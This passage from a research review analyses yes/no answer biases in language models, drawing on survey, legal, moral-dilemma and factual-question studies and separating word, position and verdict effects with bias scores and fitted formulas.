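The table shows each result recomputed as if half of the correct answers were "yes", so that the studies can be compared. It is sorted from the strongest yes-bias to the strongest no-bias. The last column shows the percentage of the model's errors that are in the direction it favours, where 50% would mean no bias.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Bias score | Errors on the favoured side |
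|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B, reasoning about probability | 52% | +0.84 | 94% |
| davinci-003, grammar | 56% | +0.78 | 94% |
| Typical judge, feedback on code | 61% | +0.71 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 4B, claims worth checking | 67% | +0.47 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning about probability | 69% | +0.10 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning about probability | 69% | −0.25 | 70% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, reasoning about probability | 56% | −0.66 | 88% |

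Llama 3.1 8B after instruction tuning has an absolute bias score of 0.07 on everyday knowledge, which would put it near the middle of the table. People scored about +0.10 in the surveys Krosnick reviewed, which would put them next to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model in the table with a bias score above +0.4 or below −0.4 answers at most 67% of a balanced set correctly, so the largest biases come from models that are close to guessing.

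## Asking the same question in opposite forms

The bias scores in the previous section depend on an answer key, and researchers can disagree about the key, as the dispute over grammar shows. A flip pair, which is a question and its opposite, needs no key. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a news report on a study of moral dilemmas, gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The two questions are whether you leave the meeting to help and whether you stay rather than help. Reasonable people may choose either option, but answering "no" to both questions is a contradiction.

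Flip pairs also keep some preferences from being mistaken for bias. Someone who always prefers to do nothing says "no" to leaving and "yes" to staying. These answers are consistent, so they add nothing to the bias score. A researcher who asked only about leaving would take the "no" as a sign of no-bias.

Most studies report how often a model said "yes" to each form, but not how often it said "yes" to both forms of the same question. If the shares for the two forms are p and q, the bias score is p + q − 1. A model that says "yes" to 70% of questions and to 50% of their opposites must say "yes" to both forms of at least 20% of the questions, and could do so for as many as 50%. If p + q = 1, we can't tell from the shares whether the model ever contradicts itself.

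The method fails when "no" can be the right answer to both questions, as with "Is the soup hot?" and "Is the soup cold?" when the soup is lukewarm. The method also fails when the model misunderstands one of the questions.

### Opinion surveys

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of acquiescence in language models. The researchers tested seven models based on Llama 2 and two versions of GPT-3.5. They took 176 questions with two possible answers from the American Trends Panel, a survey of US opinion by the Pew Research Center, and rewrote each as a yes/no question that suggested the first answer. One question asked whether the country was more united or more divided than before the pandemic, and its rewritten version began "Wouldn't you agree that" and named "more united". They asked each version 50 times and measured how much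 more often the model chose the first answer when the question suggested it.

Six of the nine models moved towards agreeing by a statistically significant amount, between 2 and 19 percentage points. Llama 2 13B moved 12 points the other way, and two of the smaller chat models showed no clear change. The paper concludes that models generally don't behave like people, but these results look more like human acquiescence than that suggests. The conclusion covers five survey biases together, and it also rests on a control in which Tjuatja and colleagues added typing errors to the original questions. People's answers withstand such errors, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's moved by 12 to 29 points, compared with less than 6 for the suggestive wording. If typing errors shift a model's answers that much, a small shift towards agreement is hard to interpret.

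The rewritten question always suggested the first answer, so the flip design is incomplete. The results can't show whether a model would also have agreed if the question had suggested the second.

Braun also objected to the "wouldn't you" wording, because a "yes" to it is ambiguous and because negative wording itself affects how people respond. In his own experiment, changing "Do you agree" to "Don't you agree" in English made all five models say "yes" more often, by 4 to 8 points. Four of the six shifts towards agreement in the earlier study are no larger than that, so the negative wording alone might account for them, although Braun tested a newer generation of models.

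### Legal texts in five wordings

Braun ran a larger test with plainer questions. He used about 7,600 legal texts from nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. The English tasks include deciding whether a sentence defines a term, whether a clause forbids a party from competing, and whether evidence is hearsay. The German and Polish tasks ask whether a contract clause is void or abusive. He tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o.

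Each text came with a question in one of five wordings. The neutral wording offers two named options, A and B, such as "Non-Compete" and "Other". The other four are yes/no questions about A: a plain question ("Is the sentence defining a term?") and questions that begin "Do you agree that", "Don't you agree that" and "Do you disagree that". Answering "yes" to any of the first three of these is equivalent to choosing A, while answering "yes" to the "disagree" question is equivalent to choosing B.

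He expected acquiescent models to choose A more often when the question invited agreement. In English, the tested models chose it less often. Compared with the neutral wording, the number of answers equivalent to B rose by 31% to 203% with the plain question and by 29% to 187% with the "agree" question. With "Do you disagree", four of the five models again answered "no" more often than they had chosen B for the neutral question. He concluded that models lean towards the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. In German and Polish he found no clear pattern.

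His published counts don't support this conclusion well. The table below is recalculated from them and covers the 3,394 English answers that each model gave to each wording. The first option was correct for 49.5% of the texts.

| Model | Chose the first option, neutral wording | "Yes" to the plain question | "Yes" to "Do you agree" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree" | "Yes" to the last two, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
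| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 57% | 49% |

With the neutral wording, all five models chose the first option too often, and three chose it at least 80% of the time. In one task, the neutral and plain wordings both asked whether a clause restricts a party from soliciting the other party's customers, and differed only in the allowed answers. Asked to reply "Restricted" or "Unrestricted", every model replied "Restricted" for all 84 clauses, although only half of them were restrictive. Asked to reply "Yes" or "No", the models were right on 94% to 98% of them. In this task, the models became more accurate by choosing the first option less often, so the shift doesn't show that they prefer the word "no".

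Braun also compared the number of "no" answers to "Do you disagree" with the number of B answers to the neutral question, although a "no" is equivalent to option A. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" 1,390 times, 190% more than the 479 times it chose B but 52% fewer than the 2,915 times it chose A. All five models answered "no" less often than they chose A, by 31% to 85%.

The "agree" and "disagree" questions about each text form a flip pair, so a coherent model would say "yes" to exactly half of the questions. By this measure, four of the five models have a yes-bias. They said "yes" to between 60% and 65% of the questions, which gives bias scores from +0.20 to +0.30. GPT-4o scored −0.02. Llama 3.3 70B said "yes" to 38% of the "agree" questions and 92% of the "disagree" questions, so it must have said "yes" to both for at least 30% of the texts.

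According to the paper's text, answers to the "disagree" question are inverted, so a higher count of positives means more "no" answers. But the main table reports the positive counts from the detailed tables as "yes" answers. Either the inversion wasn't applied to the counts, or the main table has the two labels the wrong way round. With the labels swapped, the pooled shares of "yes" become 54%, 32%, 61%, 23% and 43%, in the order of the table above. Three of the five models would then have a no-bias, and Braun would be partly right.

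The printed labels seem more likely to be correct than swapped ones. With the printed labels, GPT-4o answers the "disagree" question correctly on 88% to 95% of the texts in three small tasks, close to its 92% to 94% with "agree". With the labels swapped, it would be right on only 5% to 12%. Swapped labels are still possible, because a model could score that low by overlooking the "dis" in "disagree" almost every time. Either way, Llama 3.3 70B often gives the same answer to both questions. It answers "yes" to both on at least 30% of the texts if the printed labels are correct, and "no" to both on at least 54% if they are swapped.

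The plain yes/no question avoids the problem with labels. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma leaned towards "yes" on this question, and the other three models leaned towards "no". In the order of the table, the bias scores were +0.18, −0.23, +0.41, −0.26 and −0.26. The three negative scores come almost entirely from one task, which asked whether a clause caps a party's liability. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the 1,246 clauses, but the three models answered "yes" for between 17% and 19%. On the other six tasks combined, they answered "yes" 48% to 50% of the time, close to the correct rate of 49%.

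The instructions for the liability task count a time limit on bringing claims as a cap, and the models may not have accepted such a broad definition. That would be a disagreement about the term rather than a preference for "yes" or "no". The lean can depend strongly on the task. Llama 3.1 8B said "yes" to 92% of the questions about definitions and 37% of those about liability, though about half of the correct answers were "yes" in both tasks.

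The results look different again in German, where the five models' pooled shares of "yes" run from 43% to 67% with the printed labels, and in Polish, where they run from 53% to 81%. The Polish "disagree" question uses a verb closer to "deny", so it isn't an exact counterpart of the English one.

All these tasks supply the text to be judged, and some require legal knowledge to classify it. They are closer to reading comprehension than to recalling facts, and they give little reason to expect that models generally prefer "no" when asked factual questions in English.

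### When a model overlooks the negation

The "disagree" results may mean that the models misunderstood the question. A model that ignores a negation can appear to have a yes-bias, as factual statements illustrate.

Suppose model A always handles negation correctly but lacks 20% of the facts, and answers "yes" whenever it lacks the relevant one. Model B has every fact but misses the word "not" 20% of the time. The table gives the share of "yes" answers each would give.

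| Question | Correct answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true statement | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| The negation of a true statement | No | 20% | 20% |
| A false statement | No | 20% | 0% |
| The negation of a false statement | Yes | 100% | 80% |

Both models have a bias score of +0.20 on true statements, so true statements alone can't distinguish them. On a balanced mix of true and false statements, model A's score is still +0.20, while model B's is zero because its errors cancel out.

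The same reasoning works for models that make other mistakes. Suppose a model affirms a share p of the plain statements and overlooks the negation in a share m of the negated ones, chosen at random. When it reads the negation, it says "yes" to the negated form if it would have rejected the plain one, so it does so at the rate 1 − p. When it overlooks the negation, its rate is p. Its overall share of "yes" on negated questions is

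q = (1 − m)(1 − p) + mp,

and putting this into p + q − 1 gives

bias score = m(2p − 1).

A model that overlooks negations appears to have a yes-bias if it affirms more than half of the plain statements, and a no-bias if it affirms fewer than half.

In Braun's English data, with the printed labels, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma affirmed 67% and 75% of the "agree" questions, so overlooking "dis" would raise their scores. The formula reproduces Llama 3.1 8B's score of +0.26 if the model overlooked "dis" about three quarters of the time, and Gemma's +0.28 if it did so slightly more than half the time. Mistral and Llama 3.3 70B affirmed fewer than half of the "agree" questions, so overlooking "dis" would push their scores below zero. Their actual scores are +0.20 and +0.30, so something else must have led them to say "yes" to "Do you disagree".

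The definitions task makes up about 40% of the English data and shows the models' behaviour in more detail. The next table gives the share of "yes" answers, again with the printed labels.

| Model | "Agree", text is a definition | "Agree", text is not | "Disagree", text is a definition | "Disagree", text is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flawless model | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 93% | 56% | 22% |
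| Mistral Small 24B | 91% | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 95% | 76% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 15% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 22% | 19% | 61% |

Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral and Gemma answered "yes" to the "disagree" question more often when the text was a definition, as one would expect if they often answered as though the question had said "agree". GPT-4o correctly answered "yes" more often when the text was not a definition. Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to nearly every "disagree" question, although its answers to the "agree" question distinguished definitions from other sentences quite well. Its contradictions in this task come from a yes-bias confined to the "disagree" form.

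This doesn't happen in every task. On the liability clauses, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral and Gemma all answered "yes" to "Do you disagree" more often when there was no cap, as they should. The three models thus seem to handle "disagree" correctly on liability and incorrectly on definitions, which is odd enough to be another reason for caution about the labels. If the labels were swapped, the models would handle it correctly on definitions and incorrectly on liability.

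### Moral dilemmas

The clearest comparison with people comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which tested language models and human participants on moral dilemmas. Some questions appeared in opposite forms, so a consistent respondent would have to answer "yes" to one form and "no" to the other.

An earlier preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes a second study with 490 participants. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", but the participants didn't. The models also leaned towards "no" in the third study, which used everyday dilemmas modelled on posts to r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. According to 404 Media, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points in people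 and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5).

This gap is the bias score, so the models' scores run from about −0.10 to −0.34, corresponding to yes rates of 45% to 33%. The most biased model must have answered "no" to both forms in at least a third of the pairs.

The models also had a strong omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. When the altruistic choice required action, such as quitting a job, the models chose it about half the time. When it required no action, they chose it 99.25% of the time on average. People chose it about half the time in both cases. Omission bias can't explain the no-bias, because a preference for doing nothing leads to "no" on one form of the question and "yes" on the other.

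Some pairs may not be true opposites, however. 404 Media describes the test as asking whether the writer is in the wrong for doing something and whether they are in the wrong for not doing it. Someone who thinks both choices are acceptable would answer "no" to both without contradiction. If the models judged the writers more leniently than people did, that would look like a no-bias. People answered the same questions with a gap of only 4.6 points, so the ambiguity alone doesn't produce a large gap, but how much of the models' gap comes from leniency is unknown. Questions like the one about the roommate, where one must either leave or stay, don't have this problem.

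PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the yes–no bias appeared across models, types of dilemma and ways of prompting. It also says that people don't show the bias at all, which fits the small human gap but not the 10% figure that survey researchers give for acquiescence. Agreeing with a survey statement may not involve the same habit as choosing what to do, as these participants did. A fourth study by Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning to find the source of the bias.

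The bias is probably near its largest on moral dilemmas. They are difficult by design, so a model has no firm answer to outweigh a preference for one word. High accuracy on factual questions leaves much less room for that preference. If a model gets 90% of a balanced set right, the gap can be at most 0.20 in either direction, which is smaller than the largest gap in these dilemmas.

### Yes or no against a scale

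Another way to check a yes/no answer is to ask for the same judgement on a scale. If a model rates its support for a statement 8 out of 10 and then answers "no" when asked whether it supports it, the format must have influenced at least one of the answers.

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. They told the models to answer as survey respondents with a given age, education and political outlook. The first experiment used 210 statements on questions of value, such as whether abortion should be legal. The models rated their support from 0 to 10 in one condition and answered "yes" or "no" in another.

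Lu and colleagues counted ratings above the midpoint as support and assigned ratings at the midpoint at random. By this count, the models supported 74.5% of the statements on the scale but only 60.7% when they had to answer "yes" or "no". People seem to show the opposite pattern. In a study of Honduran households that Lu and colleagues cite, respondents were 13% more likely to say "yes" in a binary format than on a scale.

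The word "no" accounts for little of this drop. The binary format made the models more likely to oppose these statements even when they answered with digits instead of "yes" and "no". Support was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 0 meant opposition, and 58.7% when the meanings were swapped, both well below the 74.5% on the scale.

The second experiment includes a flip pair about whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative. When asked "Is this headline positive?", the models said "yes" for 23.2% of the headlines. When asked whether it was negative, they said "no" for 59.3%, and so "yes" for 40.7%. If every headline is one or the other, the two "yes" shares should add up to 100%, but they add up to 63.9%, giving a bias score of −0.36.

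Part of that score could be legitimate, because the correct answer to both questions is "no" when a headline is neutral. The scale from 1 to 6 had no middle point, so the ratings don't show how many headlines the models considered neutral. The result also varied greatly between models. The condition with neutral labels offers a check. In that condition, the models chose between the letters K and L, whose meanings were reversed in half of the trials. They called 24.6% of headlines positive, almost the same as when "yes" meant positive. The preference for "no" appeared mainly when the question was whether the headline was negative.

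The human ratings for these headlines help show which format to trust. Compared with people, the models showed no significant systematic lean on the scale but were significantly more negative in the binary format. This suggests that asking for a number better captures what a model would judge if the format didn't interfere. However, the models were imitating survey respondents, and the result might differ when a model answers for itself. Facts also don't come in degrees as support for a policy does, though a model could rate its confidence in a factual claim on a scale.

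### Pairs with a right answer

Flip pairs are most informative when the researcher knows the right answer, because the researcher can then work out how much of the contradiction comes from the model's beliefs and how much from the wording. The questions in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* allow this, because the plain form ("Is it true that…?") and the negated form ("Is it false that…?") make a flip pair. The pair's bias score is the average of the scores for the two forms.

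Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores +0.35 on the plain form and −0.15 on the negated form, for an average of +0.10. The plain score alone would suggest a strong yes-bias, but most of it comes from the model's beliefs about the conclusions. If Sonnet accepts too many conclusions as true and consistently denies that they are false, it makes mistakes without contradicting itself, and the two scores correctly average to zero. Only the remaining +0.10 indicates a preference for "yes" or a misreading. By the formula above, Sonnet could reach this average with no preference for "yes" if it overlooked the negation in about 29% of the negated questions.

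Claude Opus 4.7 shows the opposite pattern, scoring +0.02 on the plain form and −0.51 on the negated form. On a balanced set, these scores mean that it said "yes" to 51% of the plain questions and about 24% of the negated ones. It would have said "yes" to 49% of the negated questions if it had read every negation correctly and answered consistently, and to 51% if it had overlooked every negation. Opus therefore leaned towards "no" specifically when the question contained a negation. If each conclusion appeared in both forms, it rejected both forms for at least a quarter of the conclusions.

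A model may contradict itself on everyday facts, such as those in the albatross questions, because it prefers "true" or because it overlooks "not". To tell which, a researcher has to report the share of "yes" answers for each of the four kinds of question in the table of hypothetical models, rather than merge them into one rate of contradiction.

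## Separating the word, its position and the verdict

A flip pair can show that a model leans towards "no", but not why. When a prompt ends with "Answer yes or no", "no" is at once a particular word, the last option listed and a rejection of what the question proposes. Reversing the question cancels out the model's opinion but doesn't separate these three properties.

A model could answer "no" to both members of every flip pair, and so score −1, because it always picks the last option, always writes the word "no", or always rejects the proposal. If the prompt changes from "Answer yes or no" to "Answer no or yes", the model that picks the last option scores +1, while the other two still score −1. To tell those two apart, the researcher has to change the labels, for example by using "A" for yes and "B" for no, and then swapping the letters. The model that always rejects will pick whichever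 letter means no. The model that always writes "no" can't do so with these labels, so its lean should disappear.

### Crossing the question, the order and the label

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, ran a test of this kind on moral dilemmas. The paper first appeared in July 2026, and most of the figures below come from the revised version, titled *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Huang took 19 dilemmas word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues and adapted a twentieth. The revised version covers ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most ran at several reasoning settings, which control how much a model can write to itself before it answers, for a total of 23 configurations. Together they answered 1,353,104 prompts, each in a fresh conversation.

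The basic prompt contains the story, a question beginning "Do you APPROVE" about a particular action, and the instruction "Answer ONLY with yes or no." The opposite prompt differs only in using OPPOSE instead of APPROVE. Huang also reversed the options to "no or yes" and repeated all of this in 12 wordings.

Let d₁ be the bias score on these pairs when the prompt says "yes or no", and d₂ the score when it says "no or yes". A pull towards the word "no" lowers both scores. A pull towards the last option lowers d₁ and raises d₂. The two pulls therefore separate as

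word term = (d₁ + d₂)/2 and position term = (d₁ − d₂)/2.

The two terms add up exactly to d₁. Huang calls d₁ the apparent bias, because a researcher using only the usual order would see this value. A negative word term means a lean towards "no", and a negative position term means a lean towards whichever option comes last.

The word term still mixes a preference for the word "yes" with a preference for the affirmative verdict, because "yes" always expresses that verdict. To separate them, Huang asked the models to answer with a letter, with instructions such as "A" for yes or "B" for no. Crossing the verb, the meaning of the letters and the printed order gives eight prompts for each dilemma. A model that always picks A, or always picks the first option, gives the affirmative verdict in exactly half of them. The verdict term is the share of affirmative verdicts minus the share of negative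 ones, averaged over the eight prompts, so neither preference affects it. Huang repeated the test with the labels 1 and 2 and with plus and minus signs. The words "yes" and "no" still appear in these prompts to explain the labels, but the model doesn't write them.

### Two models with opposite problems

The table gives the terms for six of the ten models. The Gemini model ran with a high reasoning setting, and the others ran without reasoning.

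| Model | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Verdict (A/B) | Verdict (1/2) | Verdict (+/−) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 | −0.13 | +0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 | −0.09 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 | +0.38 | +0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.31 |
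| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the largest apparent bias of all 23 configurations. With "no" printed last, it scored −0.91, which means it answered "yes" to about 5% of the questions. Printing "no" first raises its score to about −0.48 and its yes rate to 26%. So it favors the last option (0.21), but its preference for the word "no" (0.70) is more than three times as strong.

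When Sonnet 4.5 answers with letters, its lean towards rejection almost vanishes, at +0.04. That figure is weak evidence because the model often didn't give one of the required answers, leaving only 11 dilemmas with a usable answer to all eight prompts. With the labels 1 and 2, which have usable answers for 18 dilemmas, the verdict term is −0.13, and its interval only just excludes zero. The model may have a small tendency to reject, but it is far too small to explain a word term of −0.70. The model also favoured one of the two letters by 0.40, so its preference for particular labels isn't limited to the word "no".

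GPT-5.6-Luna looks almost unbiased in the yes/no test, where its apparent bias (−0.08) and its word term are both within the margin of error. But when the answers are labelled with letters, its verdict term is +0.42, meaning it gave the affirmative verdict 71% of the time. Each action appeared in two questions, one asking whether the model approved of it and the other whether the model opposed it, so the model must have affirmed both in at least 42% of the pairs. The result is nearly the same with numerals or signs as labels.

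A balanced yes/no audit, which asks both forms of the question with the answers printed in both orders, finds a bias in Sonnet 4.5 but not in Luna. Because "yes" means yes in every prompt, the audit measures only the combined effect of the word and the verdict, which is close to zero for Luna. One explanation is that a pull towards the word "no" (about −0.45) cancels a pull towards affirming (+0.42). But when Huang used the Chinese words for yes and no as labels and swapped their meanings in half of the prompts, Luna's preference between the two words was only +0.02, while its pull towards affirming was +0.36. That makes simple cancellation less likely, though using a code may itself change how Luna answers.

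Luna is nearer to acquiescence than Sonnet 4.5 because it affirmed both "approve" and "oppose" under three kinds of label. Sonnet 4.5 leans the other way, mostly towards a word. The July version of the paper, which covered fewer configurations, reported verdict terms near zero in every frontier model and concluded that the models do not favour rejecting. The revised version reported the largest verdict terms in the newest models, and these favour affirming.

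Luna's result depends on the question, though. In a further experiment, Huang replaced the approve/oppose pair with two complete questions about opposite courses of action, as Cheung and colleagues had done. Luna's verdict term fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, with intervals that include zero, and a word term of −0.29 appeared. Approving and opposing may not be exact opposites, because a model could partly approve of an act and partly oppose it. If so, some of Luna's double affirmations would express mixed views rather than a habit of agreeing. The new questions strengthened the lean towards "no" in the two Claude models tested, from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku 4.5.

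### Measuring the model's opinion separately

To measure a model's stance on each dilemma without a yes/no question, Huang asked it to rate how acceptable the action was. The 24 versions of the rating question covered every combination of two scales (0–10 and 0–100), three wordings, both scale directions, and whether the model rated the action or its alternative. The stance, θ, is the normalised difference between the ratings of the action and its alternative, and ranges from −1 to +1. For a typical dilemma, the stance varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 across versions, while stances on different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 of the possible 2 units. So the models rated the dilemmas fairly consistently, even when their yes/no answers were contradictory.

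Huang then related the two with a simple formula. The probability that an answer favours the action is

P = σ((θ ± m)/s),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The sign is plus when "yes" favours the action and minus when "no" does. The number m measures how far the format pushes the answer, in units of the model's own stance. The number s measures how gradually the answer changes as the stance changes, so a decisive model has a small s.

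For Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, the fitted values for the word are m = −0.42 and s = 0.38. On a dilemma where the model's stance is exactly neutral, the formula predicts that 25% of its answers favour the action when that requires a "yes" and 75% when it requires a "no", which gives a bias score of −0.50. On the dilemma where it holds its strongest opinion (θ = 0.72), the figures are 69% and 95%, and the score is −0.26, because the same m changes fewer answers when the model's opinion is strong.

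This is the moral counterpart of the earlier point that high accuracy limits the bias score. The ratio m/s has the same form as the criterion c in signal detection theory, with the sign reversed. Applying the inverse of σ to each of the two yes rates and averaging the results gives m/s.

A bias score near zero can therefore come from easy dilemmas rather than from an unbiased model. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and in the fit its flat score comes from a push towards "no" offset by a push towards the first option. GPT-5.4 mini was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed no clear lean towards either word, which is much better evidence that a model doesn't favour one word. But its verdict terms in the table are between +0.22 and +0.31, so even this model isn't free of bias in every format.

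Huang tested the formula on ten new dilemmas with Haiku 4.5, fixing the predictions before decoding any of the yes/no answers. The predicted word term was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49, while the predicted position term was −0.37 and the observed one was −0.32. Predictions for single dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and reusing the old average would have predicted the position term better. The formula summarises one model's average behaviour reasonably well, but it has not been shown to predict better than a plain average.

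### What reasoning changed

Asking a model to reason often had no effect because the model produced little or no reasoning. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of prompts, and Sonnet 5 produced none on 99.1%. Given a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. For these models, the "low" reasoning and no-reasoning conditions were therefore almost identical.

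The largest biases shrank when the models reasoned. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias went from −0.91 to −0.22, Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.42, and Claude Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04. At its maximum reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 typically used 656 tokens. Its position term went from −0.13 to −0.02, but its word term stayed near −0.15. Part of this comparison is uncertain, because Huang collected the answers at the maximum setting about two weeks after the others. The decoder also rejected 2,400 of them, nearly all because the model had put its answer in bold. Counting those answers gives a word term of −0.11, so the tendency towards "no" remains.

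Apparent bias is a poor guide to whether reasoning helps. Luna's apparent bias was −0.08, −0.07 and −0.09 with no, low and high reasoning, while its verdict term fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22. A researcher who counted "yes" answers would have concluded that reasoning made no difference. In GPT-5.4 mini, apparent bias was +0.01 with no reasoning, +0.19 with low and +0.11 with high.

### Answers in the model's own words

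Huang also removed the answer code. The models had to say in their own words what they would do, without "yes", "no" or a letter, and two other models from different families then classified each reply by the course of action it chose. Both judges found that 97.5% of the 23,035 replies, which came from 21 configurations, committed to one course. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply committed to a course.

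The agreement shows that the replies are easy to classify, but it doesn't show that they are free of bias. Their match with the other measures is better evidence of that. Across dilemmas, the stance in the free replies had a median correlation of 0.87 with the stance from the ratings, and 0.87 with the yes/no stance averaged over both forms of the question. The three methods share few surface features, so a shared opinion is the simplest explanation for the match. Huang concludes that the bias comes from forcing a decision through a code, not from asking for a decision.

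### How far the dilemma results reach

The dilemmas have no right answers. The main comparisons also leave out two dilemmas about a veterinary case, which several models refused to answer, so each comparison uses 18 dilemmas or fewer. Huang's simulation suggests that the 95% intervals contain the true value only about 90% of the time, which matters for terms close to zero but not for the largest ones. The models also changed while keeping the same names. On matched prompts run seven weeks apart, a measure of Sonnet 4.6's order effect shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, while its bias score stayed at −0.27.

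Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, used a larger set of up to 105 short moral stories and collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages. They asked both whether an act was wrong (for example, "Was what Finn did wrong?") and whether it was right. With plain questions, every combination of model and language leaned towards "no". The average bias score was about −0.22, converted from −0.11 on a scale half the size. Sonnet 5 also leaned towards "no" here, although it had leaned slightly towards "yes" when Huang asked whether it approved or opposed.

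Huang and colleagues also had the models choose between letters that stood for full statements. The models favoured the second statement by 0.05 and the statement containing the term named in the question by 0.08. The preference for the named term was positive in every combination of model and language. It is a weak form of agreeing with the question, and it appeared in models that wrote "no" too often on the same kind of story. A model can thus be biased towards the word "no" and still tend slightly to accept what the question suggests.

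With negative questions, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", the word "yes" doesn't reliably show which verdict the model means. Huang and colleagues asked models to reply with a sentence that began with "yes" or "no". They then interpreted each reply in two ways, by applying a fixed rule to the first word and by having Claude Sonnet 5 read the whole sentence. The two interpretations conflicted in 31.3% of replies to negative questions and 3.3% of replies to plain ones. Human readers in four languages agreed with Claude's interpretation on 95.5% of a sample of replies. The shift towards "yes" that Braun found with "Don't you agree" may therefore include answers that meant "No, I don't".

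Order effects also vary in direction. In the sycophancy study by Huang and Zhang, the order of the options clearly changed the answers in 20 of 90 comparisons, most of them involving GPT-5 mini. That model favoured the last option by 23.3 percentage points when it answered yes or no, and the first by 15.8 points when it restated its view freely.

### Questions with right answers

The most direct test of whether the split carries over to facts would vary whether the statement is negated, the order in which the answers are printed, and what each label means, in every combination. The available experiments cross only some of these factors.

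The closest test is in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, which paired pictures with true/false statements and printed "true" and "false" in both orders. As noted earlier, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "true" 74% of the time when "true" came first and 98.5% when it came last. If the statements are exactly balanced between true and false, these rates give bias scores of +0.48 and +0.97, which Huang's formulas split into a word term of about +0.73 and a position term of about −0.25. So both the word and its position affect answers even when the questions have right answers, and the last option again has the advantage. But "true" is always the affirmative verdict in this test, so the word term might reflect a preference for the word, for affirming, or both.

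Multiple-choice tests of knowledge show strong position effects, but they confound an option's position with its label. For example, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, what type of energy a radiator gives off. The model answered "A" in all four orders of the options, although "heat" was option A in only one. In the other three, it gave "heat" a probability of 0.32 to 0.44 and the wrong answer at A a probability of 0.56 to 0.68. Option A always came first, so the test can't show whether the model favored the letter or the position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answers of a test for teachers through all four positions and found that some models avoid option D. It notes the same limitation.

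A full-factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the factors, avoids this problem. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, ran five such experiments with GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. They varied the order and labels of the options, the framing of the question and whether the model had to justify its answer. Order and labelling each had its own effect, and framing and asking for a justification changed the size of those effects. According to Columbia Business School (2025), where both researchers work, the models consistently favoured the first option, the opposite of what Huang found for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The models were judging similarity, a task that again has no answer key.

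On factual questions, there is good evidence that the position of the answer word affects a model's answers, and the word itself plausibly does too. But none of these experiments isolates a tendency to affirm. If a model's confidence in a fact affects its answers the way its stance on a dilemma does, a test for this tendency should use facts the model is unsure of.

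## Answer probabilities and what happens inside the model

A recorded "yes" doesn't show how close the model came to answering "no". The probabilities behind the answer do, and researchers can adjust them to see whether a bias goes away. The useful quantity is the difference between the two log-probabilities, called the margin. For a question Q,

m(Q) = log P(yes | Q) − log P(no | Q).

The margin is the natural log of the ratio between the probability of "yes" and the probability of "no". The model answers "yes" when the margin is above zero. Probabilities of 0.55 for "yes" and 0.45 for "no" give a margin of 0.2, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a margin of 4.6.

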